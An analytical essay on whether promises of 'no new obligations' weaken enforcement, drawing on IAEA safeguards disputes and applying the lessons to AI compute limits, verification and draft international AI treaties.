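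The General Conference asked for an explanation, and in August 2013 the Director General issued an 11-page report, GOV/2013/38. It explained the history and said political considerations would play no part, but it raised more questions than it answered. The Secretariat held six technical meetings with members in the first seven months of 2014 and then issued a second report of more than 60 pages.

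In its 2014 *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (GOV/2014/41), the IAEA promised that its new approach to safeguards would create no additional rights or obligations for states or the agency, and would not modify "the interpretation of existing rights and obligations".

The promise rules out changes to states' obligations and to how the agency interprets them, but it allows changes to inspection methods. It is stricter on interpretation than the American backfit rule, which allows new interpretations when the safety gain justifies the cost. The assurance applies in both directions, so a state can't use the new approach to argue that it now owes the inspectors less.

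The assurance was initially weak in form because it was in a staff report that the Director General had asked the Board only to take note of, which implies neither approval nor disapproval. Russia therefore wanted the General Conference to repeat the assurance in a resolution. It proposed a paragraph to do this, along with six other new paragraphs, in the debate of 24 September 2014 (IAEA, *Record of the Fourth Meeting*, 2015). Brazil offered a list of eight assurances, including one that states would not have to provide more information than their existing legal obligations required.

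Nobody objected to the assurance itself, but several delegations disliked being asked to write it out. Britain said a list would be repetitive and controversial. Sweden thought Russia's additions would polarise the discussion further. The United States complained that some of these additions went well beyond what the Secretariat had promised. It objected particularly to a demand that the Secretariat describe and defend its information before the Board when it suspected undeclared activities in an uncooperative state without a protocol.

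The final resolution did stress the assurances, according to Berdennikov's (2014) *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*. It also required the agency to consult closely with each state and get its agreement on practical arrangements for inspections in the field, unless these were already in place. That clause may matter more than the assurance, because a state that can't object to a new duty can still argue for months about how inspectors will carry out an existing one.

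### Rockwood's warning

Laura Rockwood, a senior lawyer at the IAEA until November 2013, had worked on its safeguards agreements since 1985. In her article, written just before the September 2014 meetings, she warned that the dispute could lead the agency to lose powers it already had.

Some states argued that the IAEA's right to look for undeclared material came only from the Additional Protocol. If so, a state without a protocol, such as Iran, could stop the IAEA from investigating signs of hidden material. Rockwood replied that the right comes from the 1972 text, and that the Board had confirmed it several times before anyone had thought of a protocol. She still considers the protocol useful because the 1972 text gives inspectors few practical tools for exercising the right.

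Other critics accepted that the agency could follow up signs of undeclared activity but denied that it could go looking for them. Rockwood called this disingenuous, because inspectors are unlikely to find such signs without looking. Her argument seems stronger, because the drafters explicitly rejected a text limited to reported material. But she was also defending a legal position she had spent much of her career building.

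The assurance had a weakness: the IAEA promised to keep the existing interpretation while its members disagreed about what that interpretation was. On Rockwood's reading, the promise let inspectors keep searching for undeclared material in every state with a comprehensive agreement, while on the rival reading it confined them to declared sites in any state without a protocol. Both sides could therefore support the assurance and still disagree. An AI regulator that promises "no new interpretation" should attach the interpretation it means, with examples of what inspectors may do.

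At an IAEA symposium in October 2014, Grigory Berdennikov, who led the Russian delegation, discussed much of what Rockwood had written about, without mentioning her. He described safeguards as "a living organism" that had to adapt, and he accepted that the IAEA could assess signs of undeclared activity in a state without a protocol. Some of the states she criticised would not concede that much. However, he wanted the agency to ask the state for an explanation first and, if that failed, to let the Board decide what to do.

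He also demanded a complete list of objective state-specific factors, since the present list includes the quality of a state's cooperation, which he thought depended on the Secretariat's opinion. His other main demand was that the agency use information from third parties only if they provided it officially and openly.

The demand about information would have done the most damage to detection. Governments that learn of a hidden facility from a spy or an intercepted call will often keep quiet if they have to reveal their source. Hibbs points out that Russia had itself given the IAEA information about South Africa's weapons work in the early 1990s. Still, the worry about false information was reasonable. Before the 2003 invasion, the United States claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA correctly found no sign of this, partly thanks to information from Russia.

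### What happened to inspections afterwards

Nobody appears to have measured how the assurance affected inspections. Measuring this would be difficult because every state received the assurance at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and because the agency's budget and workload were also changing.

The nearest thing to evidence is the IAEA's own account from August 2025. The agency had revised how it plans inspections, using standard estimates of how long a state would need to complete each route to a bomb. Routes that are quicker or involve more sensitive material get more attention. In almost all of the 45 states where the agency had applied the revised procedure, the expected number of field activities a year stayed the same or fell. In a few it rose slightly.

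This is compatible with a promise of no new burdens, but it doesn't show that the promise worked. All 45 states already had the broader conclusion, so they are the states the IAEA has least reason to inspect more. The IAEA also says it had to stay within its existing resources, which would have limited inspections anyway.

In 2025, eleven years after the assurance, the IAEA was still adapting the revised procedure for states without the broader conclusion. The dispute may have contributed to the delay, though the technical work could also explain it. The agency repeated the assurance almost word for word when it introduced the new procedure, so it evidently still thinks members need to hear it.

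The assurance hasn't stopped the agency from using newer methods. In 2025 it acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field. These figures measure activity, and nobody knows what share of hidden programmes that activity would detect.

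### The small quantities protocol

Some states have kept terms that the IAEA considers inadequate. In 1974 the agency standardised a "small quantities protocol" for states with little or no nuclear material. The original version suspends most of the comprehensive agreement, so the state doesn't have to send an initial report on its material and the agency can't carry out inspections there.

The small quantities protocol saves effort when a state has nothing to inspect. But the IAEA cannot reliably confirm this, because the protocol suspends the reports and inspections that would show it. In 2005 the IAEA's Board called the original protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a revised version, which restores the reports and inspections and is not available to states that have or plan a nuclear facility.

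The Board could refuse to offer the old text to new applicants, but each state that already had a protocol had to agree to the revised text before it applied. By mid-2025, 86 states had the revised version in operation and 13 still had the original. The IAEA reported that in 2024 Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone switched to the revised text, while Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave up their protocols.

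Saudi Arabia was by far the most important of these. It had been building a small research reactor and planning nuclear power plants under terms meant for states with almost no nuclear activity. Most of the 13 states that remain probably have very little to hide, so the gap is now fairly small. But getting this far took 20 years of persuasion, and the exemption still has no end date.

The IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion for states that keep the original protocol, a modest sanction that doesn't need their consent. In June 2026 the European Union again called on these states to update or rescind the protocol. A state that does neither loses some credibility, but the IAEA still can't send inspectors there.

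### Iran and the duty to report new facilities

Iran's dispute with the IAEA over new facilities shows how much can depend on a technical annex. Each comprehensive safeguards agreement has "subsidiary arrangements" that set out working details. One provision, Code 3.1, specifies when a state must give the agency design information about a new nuclear facility.

Under the 1976 version of the rule, Iran had to report a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material first entered it. It could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant without telling anyone. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the Board asked states to report a facility as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the change only in February 2003, after an opposition group had revealed its enrichment plant at Natanz.

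In March 2007, after the UN Security Council had tightened sanctions, Iran announced it was going back to the 1976 version. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the newer one. The IAEA replied that Iran couldn't change or suspend its subsidiary arrangements by itself, because its agreement requires both sides to consent.

The difference mattered in September 2009, when Iran told the agency about Fordow, an enrichment plant it was building inside a mountain. Iran should have reported the plant years earlier under the newer version, but it was still on time under the old one because no nuclear material had arrived. Earlier that year, the IAEA's legal adviser had said that Iran's position was inconsistent with its subsidiary arrangements, but that it was difficult to call this alone a breach of the safeguards agreement. The legal consequences were therefore uncertain even if the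 agency was right about which version applied.

Iran agreed to apply the newer version again from January 2016, but in February 2021 it stopped applying both that version and the Additional Protocol. Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear facilities in June 2025. Inspectors had never seen inside the plant by November 2026, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

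The wider problem since the war has been getting any access at all. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) notes that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material it could not verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. A report by the IAEA (2026) quotes Iran's reply that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

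In this dispute, the IAEA itself has insisted that obligations have not changed. When Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that a national law could not create obligations for the agency (IAEA, 2025). Two days later, he announced practical steps for resuming inspections and said that they did not change either side's rights or obligations (IAEA, 2025). A promise of fixed obligations can therefore protect inspectors from a state that wants to loosen the rules, but without access it gave them only a legal position.

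### Reactors under old contracts

Nuclear export rules also include a form of grandfathering. In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT are exempt. The condition did not apply to contracts that members had already signed. For countries that joined the group later, it applied only to agreements they made after joining.

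Pakistan has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, so it can't meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's condition that buyers accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. China joined the group in 2004, after building one reactor for Pakistan at Chashma and agreeing to build a second. Both were exempt because China had agreed to them before joining. China then agreed to supply two more and maintained that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States disagreed, but the group decides by consensus and has no court, so nothing stopped the project. These two reactors were running by 2017, and China has since built two much larger ones near Karachi.

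IAEA inspectors can visit all these reactors under agreements that cover them individually, so the exemption didn't remove inspections at the plants. It did weaken the pressure on Pakistan to accept inspections everywhere else.

An AI agreement could face the same difficulty if exporters agreed to sell advanced chips only to countries that admit inspectors. An exemption for a signed order of 50,000 chips would end once the chips were delivered, but an exemption for a general agreement on "cooperation in computing" could cover new orders for decades. Negotiators could avoid this by listing the exempt contracts, with quantities and delivery dates, before the rule takes effect.

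### Equal treatment for Japan

Japan obtained a different kind of promise. Several European states already had a common inspection system, Euratom, and wanted the IAEA to rely partly on its work. Japan feared that its nuclear industry would face heavier inspections than its European competitors, so it asked for treatment no less favourable than Euratom's. It signed the NPT in 1970 but didn't ratify it until 1976.

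Japan's safeguards agreement, in force since 1977, has a protocol that grants this only if Japan's own inspection system is comparably independent and effective. That condition gave Japan a reason to build a good national system, which also made the IAEA's work easier.

An equal-treatment promise doesn't limit how strict inspections can become. If the IAEA doubles its demands on Euratom, it can double them for Japan. The promise does make concessions to one party harder to grant, because the IAEA may have to offer the other the same. An AI developer that mainly fears losing ground to a competitor may value equal treatment almost as much as a freeze, and the regulator gives up much less.

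But the parties have to agree on what counts as equal. Under the IAEA's old criteria, states with the same facilities got roughly the same inspections. Under the state-level concept, the agency applies the same procedure to states with the same type of agreement, but the resulting inspections may differ. Russia's complaint was largely that equal treatment is harder for outsiders to check under the state-level concept.

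### Where better methods were enough

For a state without an Additional Protocol, the main obligations have hardly changed since 1972, but inspection methods have improved enormously. The better methods have helped most at places inspectors already had the right to enter, where it is now much harder to hide what happened. In 1985, an inspector could count the containers at a declared plant. Today, an inspector with the same right of access can also wipe a surface with a cotton cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory, where a few particles may show that someone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level.

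Better methods also worked where the agency needed no permission, such as when it studied satellite images and published research. These sources can suggest where a hidden facility might be, but they usually can't show what is happening inside it, so inspectors then need access.

Fixed obligations did not give inspectors enough access. In North Korea, the IAEA found a discrepancy but couldn't visit the sites that might have explained it. In states with the original small quantities protocol, its right to inspect was suspended. Very short notice doesn't solve this problem if inspectors can visit only declared sites, because a state that wanted to cheat would build elsewhere. The proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would permit inspections with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi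 nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

The IAEA could promise "no new obligations" in 2014 because the original obligation was broad. If the drafters had accepted the proposal to inspect only reported material, the same promise would have kept inspectors away from undeclared sites in any state that did not agree to a protocol. The wording of the first stage therefore matters more than the wording of the assurance. If AI developers had to let inspectors check "all training runs above 10^26 operations", inspectors could adopt new methods of finding unreported runs without a new obligation. If the duty covered only "all training runs that the developer reports", inspectors would have no right to check unreported runs, even if better methods could find them.

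Even the broad version has a limit for AI that nuclear inspectors rarely face, because a training compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve and models need less compute to reach the same capability. A nuclear duty defined by material has stayed relevant because uranium and plutonium are as useful for weapons now as they were in 1972.

### What AI governance authors take from the IAEA

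Writers on AI have debated for years whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". Critics argue that the technologies are too different, that enforcement would be weaker, and that states play a different role in AI. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets this debate aside and assesses whether each of 24 IAEA verification tools has an equivalent for AI, how feasible that equivalent would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it could be feasible.

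Krawec discusses three tools in detail. The most feasible is a public database modelled on the IAEA's collection of open sources, which analysts use to check states' declarations. A version for AI could gather model releases, patents, leaks and chip shipping records. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about their uranium trade, and AI developers could similarly publish more about incidents and outside audits. She rates a compulsory inventory as the least feasible of the three. Nuclear facilities must list all their material, and data centres could list their chips and other hardware, but this would require a central body with the power to demand the lists.

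Krawec's ratings depend largely on consent, with the tool that requires nobody's consent first and the one that requires a new legal authority last. Similarly, the IAEA could start buying satellite images quickly but has spent almost 30 years asking states to accept the Additional Protocol. Krawec's paper doesn't cover the legal agreements themselves, so it doesn't discuss how an AI agency could extend its powers after states had joined.

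Mauricio Baker comes closer to this question in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He recommends building an early, incomplete verification system whose authorities and precedents would let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. A broad assurance of no new obligations could hinder this if the first system was narrow. If a treaty began with Krawec's hardware inventories, for instance, its inspectors would need the right to look for unlisted data centres from the start, even if they had no good way of finding them yet.

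## How a fixed rule affects enforcement as AI advances

An AI rule can become much weaker even if its wording never changes. A fixed limit on the number of calculations used to train a model permits more capable models as algorithms improve. The same number can become more burdensome as a reporting threshold, because training runs are growing and more of them cross it.

### A training limit that loosens over time

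Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a run at the limit would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, it would achieve what takes 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP today, more than twice the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

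To keep banning the same models, the limit would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the slower rate, or 4.6 × 10^21 at the faster one. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips need about a month to reach the original limit. In the same time, 37 chips could reach the 3.7 × 10^22 limit, and five could reach the 4.6 × 10^21 limit. Inspections would therefore have to be much more intrusive under either limit. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that rules based on computation would probably become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

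Governments could instead slow the improvement in algorithms so that the limit could stay near 10^24. Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions on AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. A promise of no new obligations would rule out such restrictions unless the original agreement already included them. Acting late might not work either, since nobody can yet verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

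### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and others. That work covered the years 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the initial stage of training, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works.

The newer, sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. The paper uses three families of Llama models, each with one training recipe and several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra computation adds by itself. It attributes the rest of the progress to better algorithms. Two of the families imply that the computation needed for a given capability falls four- or fivefold a year, but the third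 implies 20-fold. The full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

MIRI tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation between 2023 and 2025, including later stages of training, and found that the computation needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year. This is arguably the better measure for a training limit, which has to stop small runs from reaching a level that larger runs have already shown to be dangerous. MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% chance that it will be between 2- and 200-fold. If the 20-fold rate continued for three years, a run at the limit could then produce a model as capable as one from a run 8,000 times larger at the start.

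Other estimates are much lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold, even with later training included. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured gains may come from larger training runs, because some innovations help more at larger scales. If so, developers kept below 10^24 FLOP would miss some of the gains, and the limit would loosen more slowly than any of these rates suggests.

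An agreement could schedule its limit to fall threefold every year. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the limit would be eight times too high after three years, compared with 216 times too high without the schedule. If algorithms didn't improve, it would be 27 times too low. The schedule is probably better than a fixed limit, but somebody would still have to check it against evidence of how fast algorithms are improving.

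The number in a fixed rule can also stop measuring what matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training computation as an example of a proxy that went wrong. A rule that counts only this computation misses the growing share of improvement that developers get from reinforcement learning, another type of training, and from letting a model compute for longer when people use it.

### A reporting trigger that catches more models

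By contrast, a law that makes developers report every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP covers more models over time. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from about 30 publicly available models above that threshold in April 2025. They projected the total computation available for AI, estimated how much would go into training, and divided it among models of different sizes as developers had done between 2017 and 2023.

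| | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These figures count models rather than developers, and some of the models will never reach a country that has the rule. But the workload grows several times over without any change to the law. A regulator with 30 inspectors would have had one for each model in April 2025 and would have one for every five or six by the end of 2028. Unless it hired more staff or found faster ways to inspect, the regulator would become less likely to detect a breach at any one company as the rule covered more models.

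Growth may be slower than this. Kumar and Manning assume that the computation used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two figures measure different things, since the first also accounts for a rising share of chips going to AI, but the newer figure makes the upper end of the forecast look less likely.

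Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. A threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run. If a rule covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, Kumar and Manning expect it to catch about 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But a model that was just inside the rule in 2025 could fall outside it in 2028 while being as dangerous as before.

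### Text, burden or risk

A promise of "no stricter rules" therefore has to specify whether the text, the burden on developers, or the level of risk the rule permits will stay the same. The table applies each reading to the two rules after three years. It assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year and training runs grow fourfold a year, both roughly their rates over the past decade.

| What stays the same | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Reporting above 10^25 FLOP |
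|---|---|---|
| Text | 10^24 | 10^25 |
| Burden | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Risk | 4.6 × 10^21 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

"Burden" here means how far a rule's limit falls below the largest training runs developers would otherwise make. A ban at 10^24 burdens a developer more if it could have trained a model 1,000 times larger rather than ten times larger. Under this reading, a developer could ask the government to raise the limit every year and argue that the promise required it. Under the risk reading, the government could use the same argument to lower the limit every year. After three years, the two limits would differ by a factor of nearly 14,000.

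A rule's text is the easiest part to check, so most promises will freeze it by default. If the rule is a ban, freezing the text lets the developer benefit from better algorithms. If it is a reporting rule, developers face a growing burden, and those that asked for the promise may be surprised to end up worse off. The FRONTIER Act would allow its thresholds to be raised but not lowered, which would solve only the problem of the growing reporting burden.

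### When a breach pays

A developer that cares only about money will comply if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds its gain from a breach. With a gain of 100 and a 0.6 chance of detection, the penalty must be above 167. If the chance falls to 0.3, the penalty must be above 333.

The gain from a breach is unlikely to stay at 100, because a more capable model is worth more to whoever trains it illegally. Suppose the gain grows by 30% a year and the law caps the penalty at 400. Suppose also that inspectors detect 60% of breaches at first, but that share falls by ten percentage points a year because their methods are frozen.

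| Year | Gain from a breach | Expected penalty, frozen methods | Expected penalty, updated methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 240 | 240 |
| 1 | 130 | 200 | 240 |
| 2 | 169 | 160 | 240 |
| 3 | 220 | 120 | 240 |
| 4 | 286 | 80 | 240 |

If inspection methods are frozen, a breach is profitable from the second year. If inspectors keep detecting 60% of breaches, it isn't profitable until the fourth year, when the capped penalty becomes too small to deter it. Deterring a breach that year would require raising the cap to about 476, or to more than 1,400 with frozen methods. A cap tied to turnover, as in the EU, rises as the company grows, but the FRONTIER Act's fixed daily maximum would not.

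*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses nearly the same condition for companies that handle personal data, and treats better detection as more effective than a larger penalty. In its example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is therefore 32% in one audit and about 69% over three annual audits.

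If the technology changes so that the same test detects only 40% of faults, the chance of catching a fault in one audit drops to 16%. The auditor could bring it back to 32% by checking 16 controls instead of 8. A company that insisted on freezing the method could therefore face twice as many checks, unless the promise also froze their number.

Raising penalties may not fully compensate for weak inspections. In simple inspection games, where each inspection uses some of the inspector's resources, a higher penalty leads the inspector to inspect less often, because fewer inspections are needed to deter the same breach. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews this "paradox of penalties" and notes that inspections also fell in laboratory experiments when punishments rose. But offenders responded to the penalties more than theory predicted, so higher fines still have some value.

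Negotiators can also try to reduce what a country gains by breaking an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the stability of an AI agreement depends largely on how much the first country to break it improves its chance of winning the race. Verification helps reduce that gain by making a large secret lead harder to build.

### Less time to respond

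When one country breaks an arms-control agreement, the other usually responds by no longer complying either, and rarely by imposing a fine. The threat of that response deters a country only if its rival would find out about the violation in time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to overtake the leader. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and computing capacity doubles every six months. A breach that begins after 12 months of full compliance takes only 8.6 months to succeed, and one that begins after 24 months takes 5.7, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed.

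A one-year deadline for discovering a breach suits the start of this pause. A year later, inspectors who took ten months would meet the deadline but be too late. In Gan's example, deterrence requires monitoring that produces 0.032 findings a month at the start and 0.067 two years later. If the countries kept monitoring at its original level, the chance of catching a breach in time would fall from about 32% to 17%.

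Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's payoffs, both will pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, they will pay until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, they never start. The payoffs are invented, so the dates aren't forecasts. The dates also depend on other assumptions. If computing capacity doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. But in this model, cheaper inspection methods make the agreement last considerably longer, and a clause that froze methods would prevent that.

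### Why violations may become easier

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect violations to become easier over time, as factories make more and faster chips and algorithms become more efficient. They consider it "likely unviable" to prevent any fixed amount of computation or any particular capability indefinitely. The RAND working paper had not gone through formal peer review, but this conclusion follows fairly directly from those trends.

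Baker and colleagues suggest using verification mainly to watch the most advanced models. Inspectors would help governments understand new capabilities early, so that defences are ready before many others can build models with the same capabilities. If defenders needed longer, governments could slow the growth in computing power by regulating the making and buying of chips, and perhaps expensive experiments with algorithms, though Baker and colleagues call this option costly. They also recommend reassessing conservative thresholds periodically as understanding improves.

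Their own definition of large-scale computing is the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months, with no fixed number for what counts as high-end, which changes as the industry advances. This keeps inspectors away from consumer hardware, but the smallest run they examine gets more powerful every year. The aim is to control when old capabilities spread, on the assumption that they eventually will.

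Freezing inspection methods is a particular problem for such a system because its parts depend on each other. Inspectors have to confirm both that a country's declared computing follows the rules and that it has no large undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues point out that the system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors detect 80% of breaches in declared data centres but only 30% in undeclared ones, a country that wants to cheat faces a chance of being caught closer to 30%. Raising the first figure to 95% would hardly help if a promise prevented inspectors from improving the second. Many of the technical methods are also unbuilt or untested, so a freeze today would keep inspections close to their least effective.

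### What stable rules do for enforcement

There is still a reasonable case that fixed rules strengthen enforcement. A company that knows its duties for the next five years can build its record-keeping around them, and it has fewer excuses for not complying. It may also disclose more, because it has less reason to fear the ratchet effect. Courts need to settle the meaning of each term only once, and inspectors get better at applying rules that don't change. Stability doesn't guarantee any of this, as the long dispute over routine maintenance at American power plants shows, and nobody seems to have measured these benefits for AI.

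Most of them don't require frozen methods.

| Benefit | If obligations are fixed but methods can improve |
|---|---|
| Clear duties | Survives, though companies can't predict every check |
| Fuller declarations | Mostly survives, if new methods don't expose more secrets |
| Less litigation | Partly survives, since companies may argue that a new check is really a new duty |
| Experienced staff | Partly survives, since inspectors know the duties but must learn new methods |

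Suppose stability raises the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.75. If methods are frozen and lose half their effectiveness, the chance falls to 0.375, and the penalty needed to deter a gain of 100 doubles from about 133 to 267. If methods keep up with the technology but half the benefit of stability is lost, the chance is 0.675 and the penalty needed is about 148. Freezing methods would make sense only if the technology changed very slowly, which is hard to believe of AI, or if each new method caused a great deal of confusion.

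The prospect of better inspection methods can even make companies' declarations more honest. If a company must keep its records until 2030, it has to consider that inspectors may by then have a better test that could expose a lie it told about a training run in 2027.

The main difficulty is that a new method can reveal more than the old one. A test that confirms the size of a training run might also show how efficient the developer's algorithms are. Baker and colleagues suggest running such tests in computing clusters that both sides trust, much as Harack and colleagues do, and releasing only a little information, such as whether the developer complied. If that works, a regulator could promise that no new method will disclose more to outsiders than the old one, and stay free to improve everything else. Companies would keep the protection they probably care about most, and inspectors wouldn't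 have to use obsolete tools.

Better inspection methods can't fix an outdated obligation. Suppose inspectors learn to detect every training run above 10^24 FLOP, and three years later a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23. At the sixfold annual rate, that model is about as capable as one that would take 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP today. The inspectors would measure the run correctly and report that the developer had complied.

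## How draft AI agreements change their own rules

An agreement can avoid this problem if it gives someone the power to lower its limits without a new treaty. Two drafts linked to MIRI set out such a power in detail. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses much of the same text for a coalition led by the United States and China.

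Both drafts would stop countries from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafts would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The book's website describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study, so the power to change them matters more than usual.

### Who can lower the limit

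In both drafts, a Director-General heads the technical staff. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training limit, the boundaries of banned research, and the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring. A change lapses after 30 days unless a council approves it, and the council is very different in each draft.

| | The book's draft | The MIRI paper |
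|---|---|---|
| Council members | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China at first |
| Keeping an emergency change | Majority of members voting | Both countries |
| Exempting a particular use, such as medical AI | Two thirds of the council | The technical staff, unless either country vetoes it |
| Searching a suspected site at short notice | Majority | Both countries |
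| Dismissing the Director-General | Two thirds | Both countries |
| Amending the articles | Every member state | Both countries |

Suppose the Director-General learns that developers can now build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and lowers the limit to 3 × 10^23. Under the book's draft, the council has 24 hours to reach a consensus and then votes. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six countries could keep the lower limit, and nobody has a veto. Under the MIRI paper, the limit returns to 10^24 after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve the change.

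Neither draft prevents the Director-General from reissuing the same order on the 31st day. The Director-General could try to keep a limit in force for months against the council's wishes by doing this repeatedly, so negotiators would probably want to close this gap.

The book's draft also makes it easier to loosen the rules for everyone than for one kind of model. If all 15 members vote, raising the limit for everyone takes eight votes, provided the technical staff propose it, while exempting one kind of medical model takes ten.

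### An unwritten standstill

The MIRI paper contains no promise that its rules won't become stricter. But the United States and China hardly need one, because the voting rule lets each of them block any lasting change to the limits. This already gives China most of what it would get from a standstill clause on the 10^24 limit.

This implied standstill applies to whatever limit is currently in force. If the two countries raised the limit to 10^25 and the United States later wanted to lower it again, China could refuse, as under a trade ratchet. If they lowered it to 10^23 and China later wanted to raise it, the United States could refuse. Scher and colleagues mention only the second effect, presenting consensus as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. But consensus equally protects a limit that has become too loose. Better algorithms loosen a fixed limit over time,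 so a country that prefers weak rules can get them by refusing to lower the limit.

Suppose each council member has a 70% chance of supporting a tightening that the evidence justifies, independently of the others. Two members would both agree 49% of the time, five would all agree 17% of the time, and a majority of a 15-member council would agree about 95% of the time. Real votes aren't independent, because allies often vote together, but the calculation shows why Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a veto. They also expect the council may have to admit other powerful states, and each new veto would strengthen the standstill.

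The United States and China could still tighten the rules in practice without agreeing to change them. Under the MIRI paper, every training run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. If the United States wanted a limit of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, its inspectors could refuse every Chinese run above that size, and China could do the same to American runs. The real limit between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP is therefore whatever the stricter country will approve, and the implied standstill fully protects only the smaller runs that need no approval.

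The MIRI paper gives other countries no such protection. Brazil or India could join and recommend amendments, but the United States and China could rewrite any article without their consent. Under the book's draft, any member can block an amendment by objecting, but a council majority can still tighten the numerical limits. An ordinary member would at least know which parts could change against its will, much as members of the Montreal Protocol do.

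The voting rules also affect the chance of detecting a breach. Under the MIRI paper, a short-notice search needs both countries' consent, so either could block a search of its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's intelligence services to make up for this, and would give both governments everything the technical staff learn. These measures might reveal a suspicious building, but the IAEA's experience in North Korea shows how little inspectors can do about a suspected site they cannot enter.

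The book's draft deals more firmly with outdated inspection methods. The technical staff can update them with the council's approval, and if no method gives enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off. This is nearly the opposite of a promise to freeze methods. The risk of a shutdown gives the owner a reason to help develop better ones.

### More training for old models

Both drafts let people keep using models made before the agreement takes effect, however much computation went into them. But any further training of these models counts as post-training, and no post-training run may exceed 10^23 FLOP.

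Under the book's draft, a hospital group could, for example, use 5 × 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with published weights, on medical questions. That is about 1% of the roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the model. The group's government would have to report the run in advance, submit the training code and let the agency examine the data. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the group could go ahead.

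A start-up would need a special exemption to use 2 × 10^23 FLOP to make the same model better at programming, but it could use that much compute to train an entirely new model after going through the reporting procedure.

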